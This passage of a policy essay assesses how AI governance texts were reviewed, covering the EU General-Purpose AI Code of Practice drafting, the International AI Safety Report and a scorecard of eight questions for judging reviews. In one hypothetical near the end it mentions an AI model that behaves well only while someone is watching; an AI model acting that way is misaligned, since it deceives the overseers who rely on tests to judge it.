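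The process was at its worst in the last three months. Participants had until 30 March to comment on the third draft and saw no other draft before publication on 10 July. But Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI model providers invited to key meeting on EU code of practice* that the Commission had invited OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others to see the final version at a meeting on 2 July. A group of legislators later complained in a letter, quoted by Andrews in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, that the Commission had not consulted Parliament on major late changes, "while most providers reportedly received the full text". Other participants would have wanted to challenge changes like the removal of whistleblower protection, but they had no chance to.

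Industry did not get everything it wanted. The trade association CCIA Europe still called the code too prescriptive and said some copyright provisions had got worse. But Google's *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* says the final version came closer to supporting Europe's "innovation and economic goals than where it began", which suggests the company was fairly pleased with the direction. Torchio and Goodger criticise the late concessions but call the result an acceptable compromise. As with California's SB 53, the record shows heavy influence by companies but not capture. Enforcement has only just begun to show whether the public is worse off.

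### Who answered the objections

The chairs explained themselves in general terms. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) came with an opening statement, two lists of frequently asked questions and an explainer. These help readers understand the text, but a group that sent in a specific objection can't learn from them why the chairs rejected it. California's working group, which had only about 60 submissions to handle, did a little better. It published a summary of the feedback and how it had used it, though Bommasani and colleagues did not attribute the comments to anyone.

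The chairs wrote the drafts and also decided which objections to accept, and nobody acted as a review editor. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then confirmed that the code was adequate.

That last check turned out to be narrow. A member of the European Parliament complained that the code lets companies leave out some information on energy use that the Act requires. The Commission answered that it could only judge the code as a whole and could not amend it, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry in February 2026 and asked the Commission to explain. If the Commission is right about its powers, a mistake in one clause can't be corrected until the next revision, due by 2027.

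The EU could do better then with little extra work by publishing the last draft to everyone for two weeks, with a reply to each main objection, and by appointing review editors. The AI Act now has an independent Scientific Panel. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, names its chair and vice-chair, neither of whom drafted the first code. The Act's Advisory Forum has just elected two co-chairs, one for commercial views and one for non-commercial views. They could say whether the replies deal with what their members asked.

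### The International AI Safety Report

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report after a 2023 summit in Britain. It assesses the evidence about advanced AI and makes no policy recommendations, so companies had less reason to dispute its wording than that of the EU code.

Yoshua Bengio, who chaired one of the code's working groups, also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*. Its second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists more than 30 writers, none of them from a company that builds frontier models. Eighteen companies commented on the draft, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. About 30 civil society organisations also reviewed it. At least five of those organisations employed one of the writers, and another, NASSCOM, is the trade association of India's technology industry.

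Over 30 countries and international bodies nominated people to an advisory panel, which gave technical feedback but could not block the text. Most nominees are officials or academics, but *International AI Safety Report*, the list the British government published in July 2025, also includes Sony's chief technology officer, nominated by Japan. That list had an American nominee. The 2026 edition does not name the United States among the countries represented, and its absence made no difference that readers can see. Under the IPCC's rules, an unhappy government could have stayed and contested every line of the summary.

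The writers had full discretion over the content, which protects them from governments and companies but also from critics. They considered reviewers' comments and incorporated them "where appropriate". The report's account of this process mentions no duty to reply to reviewers, no editor to check how the writers handled comments, and no provision for signed minority opinions. A disclaimer states that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, the individual writers and advisers, or the supporting governments.

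Instead, the writers present disagreement as a range of possibilities. They call it plausible that AI progress will slow, continue or accelerate dramatically by 2030, and they draw on outside forecasts. Bengio's contributors disagree widely, and they include both Sayash Kapoor, one of the writers, and Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser, who together wrote "AI as Normal Technology". Inviting them was a strength. But readers can't find out what Narayanan objected to or whether the writers accepted his objections, and a legislator might learn more from that exchange than from the final wording.

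### A scorecard for outsiders

An outsider can judge most reviews by using public documents to answer eight questions. The EU code does well on some of these questions and badly on others.

| Question | Evidence on the EU code | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the reviewers? | Participants volunteered and the AI Office checked their eligibility, but it also chose the drafters, who judged the comments | Mixed |
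| Who paid? | Chairs and participants worked unpaid, and the Commission paid contractors with ties to AI companies | Poor |
| What ties were declared? | Chairs had to declare their interests to the AI Office, with no duty to publish them | Mixed |
| What could reviewers see? | Three full drafts, but reportedly not the workshop minutes or the last draft | Good until March 2025, then poor |
| Who could block publication? | Nobody stopped critics from publishing, though some insiders would speak only anonymously | Good |
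| Did sceptics take part? | Yes, including people who thought the code too strict and people who thought it too weak | Good |
| Were objections answered? | The chairs gave general explanations, and no editor checked them | Poor |
| Did anything change? | A great deal, in both directions, with important changes after the last comments | Mixed |

Adding these scores into a total would be misleading, because the low score on what reviewers could see affects several other rows. Nobody can object to a clause they haven't read, and including sceptics achieves little once the drafting continues without them. The poor score for payment also matters more than it seems, because a company can assign salaried staff to read every draft, while a small charity often had only one or two people following the whole process. Paying a few public-interest reviewers would have cost the Commission very little.

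The same questions can be asked about a company's risk report, although the weak points will differ. METR's reviews of Anthropic do well on replies and published disagreements, and the main worry is the company's veto, which it has not used.

### Reviews in form only

Some warning signs appear before anyone reads the text. One is a timetable that makes serious comment impossible. Participants in the EU process said deadlines for requesting a speaking slot sometimes passed before they received the document under discussion. Another is a decision made before consultation ends, such as a minister announcing the date a rule will take effect while the comment period is still open.

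Long lists of reviewers can also mislead. The International AI Safety Report thanks dozens of informal reviewers as a courtesy, among them Dan Hendrycks and Helen Toner, and its disclaimer makes clear that this doesn't mean they endorse the report. But a body that wanted to look well reviewed could print such a list after getting two lines of comments from each person. Reviewers can protect themselves by agreeing to be named only if their comments are published too.

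The usual sign in the replies is an answer to a weaker objection than the one the critic made. Suppose a critic writes that a test can't detect a model that behaves well only while someone is watching, and the drafters reply that they take testing seriously and have consulted widely. The log will show an answer even though the drafters haven't addressed the critic's point.

An unchanged draft is only weak evidence that a review was staged, weaker than many people assume. Suppose that half of all draft rules have a serious flaw, that a real review finds 80% of those flaws and a staged review finds none, and that drafters fix whatever the reviewers find. After real reviews, 60% of drafts stay the same, because 50% were sound and the reviewers missed the flaw in another 10%. After staged reviews, every draft stays the same. If the two kinds of review are equally common, learning that a draft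 did not change should lower a reader's estimate of the chance that the review was real from 50% to 37.5%.

A text can also remain unchanged after a good review for other reasons. The critics may be wrong, or they may disagree, with one wanting a higher threshold and another a lower one. The drafters may also lack the power to make the change. The EU code's drafters could not change the threshold of 10²⁵ operations for models presumed to pose systemic risks (the same figure as in Anthropic's October draft), however good the case against it, because the AI Act sets that number.

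Drafters can also make many changes for bad reasons. They may accept an objection because a powerful company made it. An outsider with only an hour should therefore find the strongest objection and read the drafters' reply rather than count the amendments. If the drafters answered that objection directly and gave a reason that a critic could test, the review probably worked, even if they changed nothing.
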